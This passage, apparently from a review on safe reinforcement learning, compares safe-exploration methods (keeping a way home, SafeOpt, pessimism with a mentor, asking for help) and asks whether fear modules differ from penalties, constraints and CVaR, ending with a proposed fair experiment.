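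*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three assumptions that make guarantees possible: every error is recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or it can get help. Most of learning theory assumes that errors are recoverable, which is reasonable for a board game but not where a fall can be fatal. The methods below rely on prior knowledge, help or both.

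### Keeping a way home

A cautious explorer goes only to places it expects to be able to return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy safe at level δ if an agent recalled at a random time could return home with probability at least δ. They assume that the agent starts with a probability distribution over how the environment might work. The agent must also be able to use what it sees in one place to learn about places it hasn't visited.

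Under this definition, safety depends on the whole policy rather than on single states. If the agent could cross the ledge in both directions with a risk of 0.1 each way, it would survive one return trip with probability 0.81 and two with probability 0.66, although both plans visit the same states. The agent also needs a single plan for getting home that works in enough of the worlds it considers possible. An agent that knows one of two paths leads back, but not which one, does not meet this requirement.

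Finding out whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The resulting policy is still safe, but it may explore less than it safely could.

They tested the method on terrain data for a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. Their simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and not get out, which is what happened when it used ordinary exploration.

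| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |

Even the most cautious of these rovers learned more than twice as much as the ordinary one, so caution doesn't always reduce learning. A level of 1 was impossible on this terrain.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the agent's initial beliefs, and the rover started with a good satellite map. The basic definition also requires only that the agent get home, so a car that knocked down a pedestrian and then drove home would satisfy it. Designers can add other constraints to the method.

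### Expanding a safe region

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from settings that the designer knows to be safe and works outwards. It tunes a quantity such as a robot's speed while keeping a safety measure *f* at or above a threshold *h*. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets out its main assumptions: the designer knows at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how quickly *f* can change. If the algorithm is confident that *f* is at least *l(x)* at a setting *x*, then another setting *x′* is also safe whenever

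$$l(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h.$$

Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second stops 30 centimetres before an edge, and each extra metre per second shortens this margin by at most 50 centimetres. Speeds up to 1.6 metres per second are then safe. If the robot tries 1.5 and stops 20 centimetres before the edge, it learns, without going over the edge, that speeds up to 1.9 are also safe.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several constraints and proves that the algorithm satisfies them with probability at least 1 − δ, given further assumptions about measurement noise and how regular the functions are. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies the idea to agents that move between states. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, uses measurements from visited states to estimate whether neighbouring ones are safe.

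A constant that is too small can remove the protection. If the robot's margin actually shrank by 100 centimetres for each extra metre per second, a speed of 1.6 metres per second would take it 30 centimetres past the edge. A constant that is too large can stop the algorithm from exploring safe settings. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that values that were too high or too low could impair exploration by StageOpt, a close relative of SafeOpt. Some popular variants avoid the problem by computing the safe set without the constant, but they then rely entirely on their statistical model of *f*.

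SafeOpt can also miss the best setting. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that the settings SafeOpt can reach depend on where it starts. For example, if a legged robot is stable when it walks and when it runs, but falls at speeds in between, an algorithm that starts at a walk will never discover running. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for sudden dangers. If the only safety signal is whether the agent fell, the algorithm can't measure the safety margin shrinking before a fall.

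Newer methods still need similar knowledge. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) guarantees that exploration finishes in finite time, and assumes a known Lipschitz constant to explore more efficiently. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also starts from a safe setting, and its safe set never shrinks. If the floor later became slippery, speeds that were once safe would stay in the set.

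### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent can avoid a danger nobody has described to it by assuming the worst about anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to a large set of possible worlds. At each step, it takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds β, then finds the policy with the best worst-case return across those worlds. It hands the decision to a mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case return of zero.

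The safety proof relies on a bleak double of the real world. For any event E, such as a fall, the double is identical to the real world until E happens, and every reward after that is zero. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can favour the real world over its double. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the double in mind and avoids E without anyone having to define it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

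$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where *w* is the initial probability of the real world and *c_E* is the double's initial probability divided by *w*. If *w* is 0.01 and *c_E* is 0.1, the agent needs β = 0.99999 for a 99% guarantee.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as its mentor and almost stops deferring. Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to behave safely. They point out that a supervisor who instead has to intervene may not recognise the steps that lead to disaster, even if the supervisor would never take them.

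The safety theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once the mentor has caused a fall, the theorem does not cover later falls caused by the agent. Intrinsic fear helps only after an event has occurred, so the two could complement each other. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and harmless events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent may avoid a new safe path as firmly as a new cliff. It assumes that the set of worlds the agent considers includes the real one, and the calculations are intractable for any rich set.

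### Asking for help

Kosoy's agent also relies on an adviser, but it decides whether to ask for help based on whether an action is safe. It acts alone only if every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the adviser might take the same action. If the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action, the agent approaches optimal performance as its planning horizon grows. The number of requests grows only as about the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many requests. However, the proof covers only a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and the agent discards hypotheses that come to seem very unlikely.

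In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that if an agent asks its mentor for help at a rate that falls towards zero, it can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides situations into many groups, so that the mentor's answer about one group doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose an agent has asked about only a few of 1,000 groups and has to guess in the rest. If a wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 4,000 times on average, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe after 50,000 wrong guesses is e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million.

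They also proved that, under two assumptions, an agent can become almost as safe as its mentor over longer and longer periods, while its rate of requests for help falls towards zero. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The mentor's advice must also remain almost as safe in similar situations, which they call local generalisation. The agent mostly follows a learned policy, but asks for help when its situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action it is considering.

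In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets them after a mistake. Over T steps, the number of requests grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that runs for a million steps would ask for help on about 3% of them if *n* is 1, 53% if *n* is 10 and 93% if *n* is 100. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so it would need a much simpler description before the bound was of any use. The researchers say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

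The agent must also recognise perfectly when a situation is unfamiliar, and it can become only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor cares only about the expected return of each trip, it will cross the ledge, and the agent will learn to cross too.

### Near misses and pain

An agent could learn about danger from near misses and minor injuries, without a mentor. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but non-fatal food poisoning, and leave this kind of learning for future work. SafeOpt already learns in a similar way, by measuring how close the robot came to the edge.

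Measuring safety margins can require far less data than counting accidents. Suppose the distance at which a car stops short of an obstacle is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The car would then hit the obstacle about once in 2,300 stops. Estimating that risk by counting crashes would take thousands of stops, but a few dozen measured distances would give a rough estimate.

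The estimate could be far off, though. If the true standard deviation were 0.4 metres, the car would crash about once in 160 stops, 14 times as often as estimated. Ten measurements would still give a standard deviation of 0.3 or less about one time in six. The calculation also assumes that crashes are extreme cases of ordinary stops, but a rare patch of ice could cause a crash even if every earlier margin had been comfortable.

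An agent can even learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. If it stumbles on the ledge but reaches the far side, an ordinary Q-learner raises its estimate of the value of crossing, just as it would after any other safe crossing. To make the agent learn caution, the designer has to count the stumble as a warning and decide how serious a warning it is. Stumbles deserve attention if one in ten ends in a fall, but if only one in a million does, the agent will learn to fear something almost harmless. The designer has to estimate that rate from earlier falls or from knowledge of how falls happen.

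Pain has similar problems. It is useful when a danger causes pain before it destroys the agent, as heat does, but it gives no warning of a fall that kills at once. Fear of pain can also prolong the pain, as it did in Mahajan and colleagues' simulation of chronic pain. A robot, moreover, can detect only what its designer has given it sensors for.

### Who bears the cost

All of these methods need some way to learn about danger, but a person's time or a simulated death can take the place of a real accident. The methods differ most when a new kind of danger appears. A rule or a memory of past accidents helps only if the new danger resembles an old one, while a method that reacts to unfamiliarity can stop the agent before the new danger has hurt anyone, provided that danger looks unfamiliar.

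| Mechanism | Source of knowledge about danger | Who bore the cost | What happens with a new kind of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | The agent's own catastrophes | The agent | No protection until the first catastrophe |
| Fear from a world model | Past collisions, uncertainty and sometimes an expert | The agent in training, and the expert | Caution if the model is uncertain |
| Pavlovian fear | Pain that the agent survived | The agent, through smaller injuries | Avoidance if the danger hurts before it destroys |
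| Reflex or shield | A designer's rule or model | The designer, and people in earlier accidents | No response unless the rule happens to cover it |
| Innate aversion | A search over many lives | Ancestors or simulated agents | Protection if the aversion is general enough |
| Fear learned from others | Demonstrations, interventions or records | Other agents, and people who supervised or labelled | Protection only after someone else has met or recognised it |
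| Keeping a way home | Initial beliefs about the environment | Whoever gathered the earlier data | Protection if those beliefs allow for it |
| Expanding a safe region | A safe start, smoothness and measured margins | Whoever established the safe start | Protection if the margin shrinks gradually |
| Pessimism with a mentor | Possible worlds and the mentor's behaviour | The mentor, plus vast computation | Avoidance if a plausible world includes it |
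| Asking for help | The mentor's answers | The mentor | A request for help if the situation looks unfamiliar |

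## Do fear modules differ from penalties and constraints?

Many fear modules produce a number that the agent subtracts from its reward or its value estimates, which is also how a penalty works. A sceptic can therefore argue that "fear" is only a new name for an old tool:

1. A fear module assigns a number, f, to each state or action.
2. Subtracting λf from the reward r gives a new reward, r − λf. An agent that maximises it faces an ordinary decision problem.
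3. A designer could write the same reward by hand, as a penalty, or treat f as a cost with a limit, in which case λ is a Lagrange multiplier.
4. The penalised or constrained agent would behave exactly like the fearful one, so fear adds nothing.

Researchers who build fear modules accept much of this. Lipton and colleagues call intrinsic fear "learned reward shaping". Mahajan and colleagues write that their Pavlovian system could in principle be seen as a part of a constrained decision process that minimizes violations. They also concede that an ordinary learner with higher punishment sensitivity might behave similarly. They prefer the Pavlovian account partly because neuroscientists know which circuits support fear, whereas brain imaging has not reliably located punishment sensitivity. That is a good reason for biologists to prefer it, but it doesn't help engineers choose between the two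 designs.

The argument doesn't cover every fear module. A reflex replaces an action regardless of the reward, and the effect of an innate starting value fades with experience, so neither is equivalent to a lasting change in reward. The argument applies best to intrinsic fear and the driving systems, but even there "shaping" is a loose description. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy because the rewards it adds and subtracts cancel out over time. Intrinsic fear subtracts λF without adding it back later, so it can change which policy is best, as an ordinary penalty can.

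### A fear model beside a safety critic

The fear model in intrinsic fear is close to a safety critic, but it is meant to estimate the chance of failure within a fixed number of steps instead of the chance of failing eventually. Balanced sampling inflates its scores.

Suppose an agent has made ten trips by the short route across the ledge and fallen once. With a fear radius of 3, every state on the fatal trip counts as dangerous.

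| State | Safety critic, γ_risk = 0.8 | Fear model, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.051 | 0.57 |
| Approach | 0.064 | 0.57 |
| Ledge | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Far side | 0 | 0 |

The critic's estimate rises as the agent nears the ledge, while the fear score is the same at all three states before the drop. The critic also scores actions, so it can distinguish stepping forward from turning back, which the fear model can't do because it scores only states.

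A larger difference is that intrinsic fear subtracts its score at every step, and Q-learning adds up these subtractions. Suppose the score were exactly right, at 0.1 for both the approach and the ledge. The agent would lose 0.1λ on reaching each of them and another λ on the one trip in ten that ends in a fall, or 0.3λ per trip on average. A plain penalty of λ for falling would subtract only 0.1λ on average. If 20 states led up to the ledge instead of one, intrinsic fear's average loss would rise to 2.2λ, although the risk of falling would be the same.

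Intrinsic fear penalises time spent near danger as well as the catastrophe itself. This may be useful if being near danger is bad in itself, but otherwise it counts the same possible catastrophe many times. A safety critic that filters actions avoids this repeated counting, because the agent uses the critic's risk estimate at each decision without adding it to the return.

### The same policy by a different path

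If a handwritten penalty equals the fear score in every state throughout training, two agents with the same experience will learn identically. To write such a penalty, however, the designer must already know what the fear model is supposed to learn. A penalty of 4 for reaching the ledge makes the agent take the long route whether the risk is one in ten or one in a thousand, much as a fear factor of 5 does, but the designer has to know where the ledge is to write that penalty. A designer who can't recognise a fall until it has happened can penalise only the fall itself.

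A penalty for falling can lead to the same final policy as a fear model, but it usually takes longer to affect earlier decisions. In ordinary Q-learning, a first fall changes only the estimate for stepping off the ledge. A later update carries the lower value back to the approach, and another carries it to the start. A fear model with a radius of 3 can penalise the move from the start to the approach as soon as it has trained on the fatal trip. The agent may need fewer falls to learn to avoid the ledge, which is important when each fall destroys a robot.

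The sceptic can reply that penalties don't have to move back one step at a time. Some algorithms use targets that span several steps, so a single update carries a penalty further back. A safety critic can also learn from a whole episode at once. A fear module may still be a convenient way to speed up learning, but experiments would have to show whether it works better than these alternatives.

### A memory that rewards can't erase

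Keeping fear in a separate memory is meant to protect it from forgetting and from later rewards. Lipton and colleagues claim, without testing it, that large negative rewards don't stop a typical deep Q-network from forgetting. The relapses that Saunders and colleagues observed in Pong make this claim plausible.

The protection comes from the stored data and the separate network, neither of which has to model fear. An engineer could give a safety critic a permanent store of catastrophes and train it on them as often as intrinsic fear trains its fear network. Sampling catastrophes more often did not help an ordinary DQN, but Lipton and colleagues did not combine this with a large penalty.

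Separation protects less against later rewards than it may seem to. Suppose a bonus is placed on the far side of the ledge, where only agents on the short route can collect it. An agent with a penalty of 40 for falling expects 1.1 points plus nine tenths of the bonus from the short route, and 2 points from the long route, so any bonus above 1 point brings it back to the ledge.

Pavlovian fear gives the same threshold when a fall causes 20 points of pain and the fear weight ω is fixed at 0.5. With a bonus above 1, the agent takes the short route on every trip. Its memory of pain is then at its strongest, but the reward still outweighs it. A 5% constraint does better because it limits the short route to at most half the trips, however large the bonus. The constraint also keeps harm separate from reward and, unlike the fear bias, doesn't allow more harm in exchange for more reward.

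### Turning fear off

A fear term that biases action choice can be kept out of the agent's values. In intrinsic fear and SAGE, however, the term is part of the learning target, so its effect spreads back to the values of earlier states.

A penalty and a Pavlovian fear module would lead to different behavior if someone built a railing along the ledge and the designer then turned fear off. An agent that had learned with a penalty of 4 for reaching the ledge would still value the short route at 1.1, so it would keep taking the long route, worth 2, until random exploration corrected the old estimate. A Pavlovian agent could return to the short route at once if it had learned accurate values before the railing went up. Its Q-learner would value the painful short route at 3.1, and with ω set to zero, the agent would choose by that value alone.

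This advantage depends on good values for the short route, and fear can prevent the agent from learning them, as it did in the T-maze. The Q-learner also receives the original punishments as part of its reward, so turning off the bias doesn't erase everything the agent learned from them.

A constrained learner can have the same advantage if it keeps reward and harm in separate critics. It can then choose actions by

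$$Q_{\text{reward}}(s,a) - \mu\,Q_{\text{cost}}(s,a),$$

and setting μ to zero leaves the reward estimates as they were. Brain-SAD weights its candidate actions in a similar way. What matters is whether the designer combines reward and harm during learning or only when the agent chooses an action, and both fear modules and constraints allow either.

### Caution that follows surprise

Unlike a fixed penalty, the Pavlovian agent's fear weight changes with its recent prediction errors. This complicates the second step of the sceptic's argument, because the agent's behaviour depends on its history as well as its current state. Adding the running average of errors to the state would turn the problem back into an ordinary decision problem, but a more complicated one.

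A designer could also change a penalty on a schedule, for instance by lowering it over the first 200 episodes. That would work if the environment stayed the same. If the goal moved after 500 episodes, the schedule would not make the agent more cautious, while a weight based on surprise would rise again. A Lagrange multiplier also adapts, but it responds to measured harm, so it rises only after the agent has exceeded its limit.

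Surprise is therefore a different reason for caution from the passage of time or past violations, but using it doesn't require a fear module. An engineer could multiply an ordinary penalty by the same running average of errors, or lower a constrained learner's harm limit when its predictions become unreliable. The useful component is the rule that adjusts the weight, and it would have the same faults in these designs, such as raising caution after a pleasant surprise.

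### A limit stated in units of harm

A constraint lets the designer specify an acceptable amount of harm, while a fear weight specifies only how strongly the agent should react. At the painful ledge, a fear weight of 0.5 happens to produce 5.5 falls per 100 trips, the same as a constraint with a limit of 5.5%, but the two no longer match when the risk changes.

| Chance of a fall per crossing | Falls per 100 trips, ω = 0.5 | Falls per 100 trips, limit of 5.5% |
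|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 8% | 8 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 12% | 2.6 | 5.5 |

These are averages after learning has settled. At a risk of 8%, the fearful agent takes the short route every time and falls more often than the designer allows. At 12%, it falls less often than allowed and gives up reward. The designer would need a new fear weight for each level of risk, whereas the limit can stay the same.

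A fear module can work inside a constraint, but the limit may then lose its plain meaning. In Brain-SAD, Rong and colleagues limit the quantity

$$\Psi = \varphi\,Q_{\text{cost}} + (1-\varphi)\,F,$$

where F is the fear score and φ sets how much weight the ordinary cost critic receives. At φ = 1, the policy would have a standard limit on predicted cost. As φ falls, the limit becomes as hard to interpret as SAGE's limit on average fear.

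Constrained learners still face the trade-off between safety and efficiency that motivates Pavlovian fear. Mahajan and colleagues cite 2023 work by Moskovitz and others that found a similar trade-off in learners with constraints.

### Judging an agent by its worst outcomes

A designer who wants to avoid disasters can also change the objective instead of adding a fear module, a penalty or a limit. For example, the agent can maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Raising returns in the other outcomes does not increase CVaR.

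In the original ledge example with α set to 10%, a fall gives a return of −3 and a successful short trip gives 6. If one short trip in ten ends in a fall, the worst tenth consists entirely of falls, so the short route scores −3 and the agent takes the long route, which scores 2. If only one in a hundred ends in a fall, the worst tenth contains one fall for every nine successes, so the short route scores 5.1 and the agent takes it. The agent switches to the long route when the risk of a fall exceeds about 4.4%.

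This objective depends on how likely a fall is, unlike the score in intrinsic fear. As α approaches zero, it becomes the worst-case objective that Heger proposed in 1994, and the agent rejects the short route if it has any known risk of a fall. But an agent that has never fallen has no falls among its worst outcomes, so without other information it would cross the ledge as readily as an ordinary learner.

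Mahajan and colleagues argue that CVaR solves the wrong problem and Pavlovian fear addresses the right one, but they assume that expected reward is the right objective. They suggest in their introduction that some damage may not be measurable on the same scale as reward, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. If a fall would destroy a company's only robot, the company may reasonably care more about the robot's worst trips than about the average.

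The distinction between fear modules and penalties or constraints makes more sense when fear is temporary. An agent that maximises CVaR stays cautious even when it knows every probability, whereas flexible fear is supposed to fade so that the agent returns to its original objective. Mahajan and colleagues also doubt that CVaR best explains why fear might slow an approach and speed up a withdrawal, though this matters much less for a robot than for a theory of human behaviour.

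### What the experiments compared

To find out whether a fear module does more than a penalty or a constraint, researchers have to compare it with good versions of both, but the main studies mostly made other comparisons.

| Fear method | Compared with | Penalty baseline | Constrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | Ordinary DQN and one that sampled catastrophes more often | None | None |
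| Pavlovian avoidance learning | Ordinary Q-learner and agents with fixed fear weights | Only the punishments in the task | None |
| FNI-RL | Other driving programs and human drivers | Not named by NTU | Not named by NTU |
| SAGE | Standard learners, imitation methods, a path planner and FNI-RL | Collision penalties in the task reward | Only FNI-RL, which limits fear |
| Brain-SAD | 14 driving and brain-inspired methods | CADRE, which penalises risky actions | FNI-RL and several driving systems, but no standard Lagrangian method |

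NTU reports that in ambiguous road situations, FNI-RL had fewer collisions and traffic violations than the programs it was compared with. NTU's account doesn't give their names, so it doesn't show whether FNI-RL outperformed an ordinary constrained learner.

The baselines in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* learned from penalties. In the field tests with the wheeled robot, the reward deducted 100 points for a collision and added 100 for reaching the goal. In the test with the hidden pedestrian, the agent lost 10 points for a collision and gained 5 for success. In the Waymo scenes, the penalty for leaving the road was ten times the penalty for a collision. The paper reports no search for the best penalty sizes, so poor results for these baselines don't show that a well-chosen penalty would fail.

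CADRE, a penalty-based system, succeeded in 93.56% of episodes in moderate traffic and 89.56% in heavy traffic, compared with 97.56% and 97.11% for Brain-SAD. However, the two systems differ in far more than how they treat danger, so fear may not explain the gap.

A more informative comparison tests parts of Brain-SAD's own fear score, which combines predicted collisions and uncertainty. Rong and colleagues removed each component in turn from the part of the system that looks ahead. Removing one lowered success by 0.2 points in light traffic and 0.9 in moderate traffic, while removing the other lowered it by 2.5 and 0.2. Which component mattered more therefore depended on the traffic, and the paper's table and text disagree about which version lacked which component. The result doesn't establish that uncertainty makes a fear score better than a plain collision predictor.

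The fear field comes closer to isolating the effect of fear because Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues tested the same kind of shield with and without it. Their results are good evidence that becoming stricter after a wrong prediction can improve an existing safety method, but they did not compare the fear field with a tuned penalty or a Lagrangian learner.

Rong and colleagues also compared Brain-SAD with SimLingo, Hybrid-Driving and SafeAuto, three systems that use language models to drive, after adapting them to their traffic simulator. In heavy traffic, the three succeeded in 95.78% to 96.67% of episodes. The best of them succeeded in only about two fewer episodes out of 450 than Brain-SAD. All three also had a longer median time to collision, at 1.2 to 1.4 seconds compared with 1.1 seconds for Brain-SAD.

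These systems have their own safety mechanisms. SafeAuto, for example, uses traffic rules written in formal logic to correct the model's initial action, which makes it more like a reflex layer than a learned fear. The comparison shows that a language-model driver can nearly match a fear-based one in this simulation, but not what would happen if a language-model agent had a fear module.

### A fair test

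A fair test would compare three agents with the same base learner, one with a tuned penalty, one with a safety critic and a Lagrange multiplier, and one with a fear module. All three would have the same catastrophe labels, prior data and amount of training. If the fear module kept a permanent store of disasters, the other two agents would have one as well. Otherwise the experiment would measure the value of extra data, as happened in part when Recovery RL was compared with a penalised agent that had no access to Recovery RL's staged collisions.

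The main measure should be the number of catastrophes during training at matched return. Counting catastrophes alone would favour an agent that never leaves the start. The researchers could run each method with several penalty sizes, harm limits or fear weights, then compare the versions that earned similar returns. They should choose these settings on separate tasks, or include catastrophes from the search for settings in the count.

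The tasks should include one in which the reward rises right up to the point of disaster. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets better feedback for a closer shave, and so has a reason to press the blade closer to the skin. Training should continue long after the agent first performs well, to reveal any forgetting. At some point the researchers should also remove one danger and add another, because a method that never forgets may do badly when the environment becomes safer.

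Such an experiment would need enough runs to detect a realistic difference. Suppose one method causes an average of 10 catastrophes per run and another causes 7. If the catastrophes occur independently, about 15 runs of each method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In practice, the experiment would probably need more runs, because one bad policy can cause many catastrophes in a single run.

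The researchers could also test the components separately. The estimate of harm could share a network with the reward values or have its own. It could affect the learning target or only the choice of action. Its weight could be constant, follow a schedule or depend on surprise. All twelve combinations could use the same harm labels. If a separate network reduced relapses whatever the other settings, the benefit would come from memory, and an ordinary safety critic could provide it too. If weights based on surprise led to fewer catastrophes than a schedule with the same average weight, that would support the central idea behind flexible fear.

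The same design would suit a language-model agent that operates a computer. The catastrophe could be permanently deleting a user's files, which the researchers could stage on disposable machines. They would have to give the penalised and constrained agents the same records of past deletions as the agent with a fear module, and count every deletion from the start of training.
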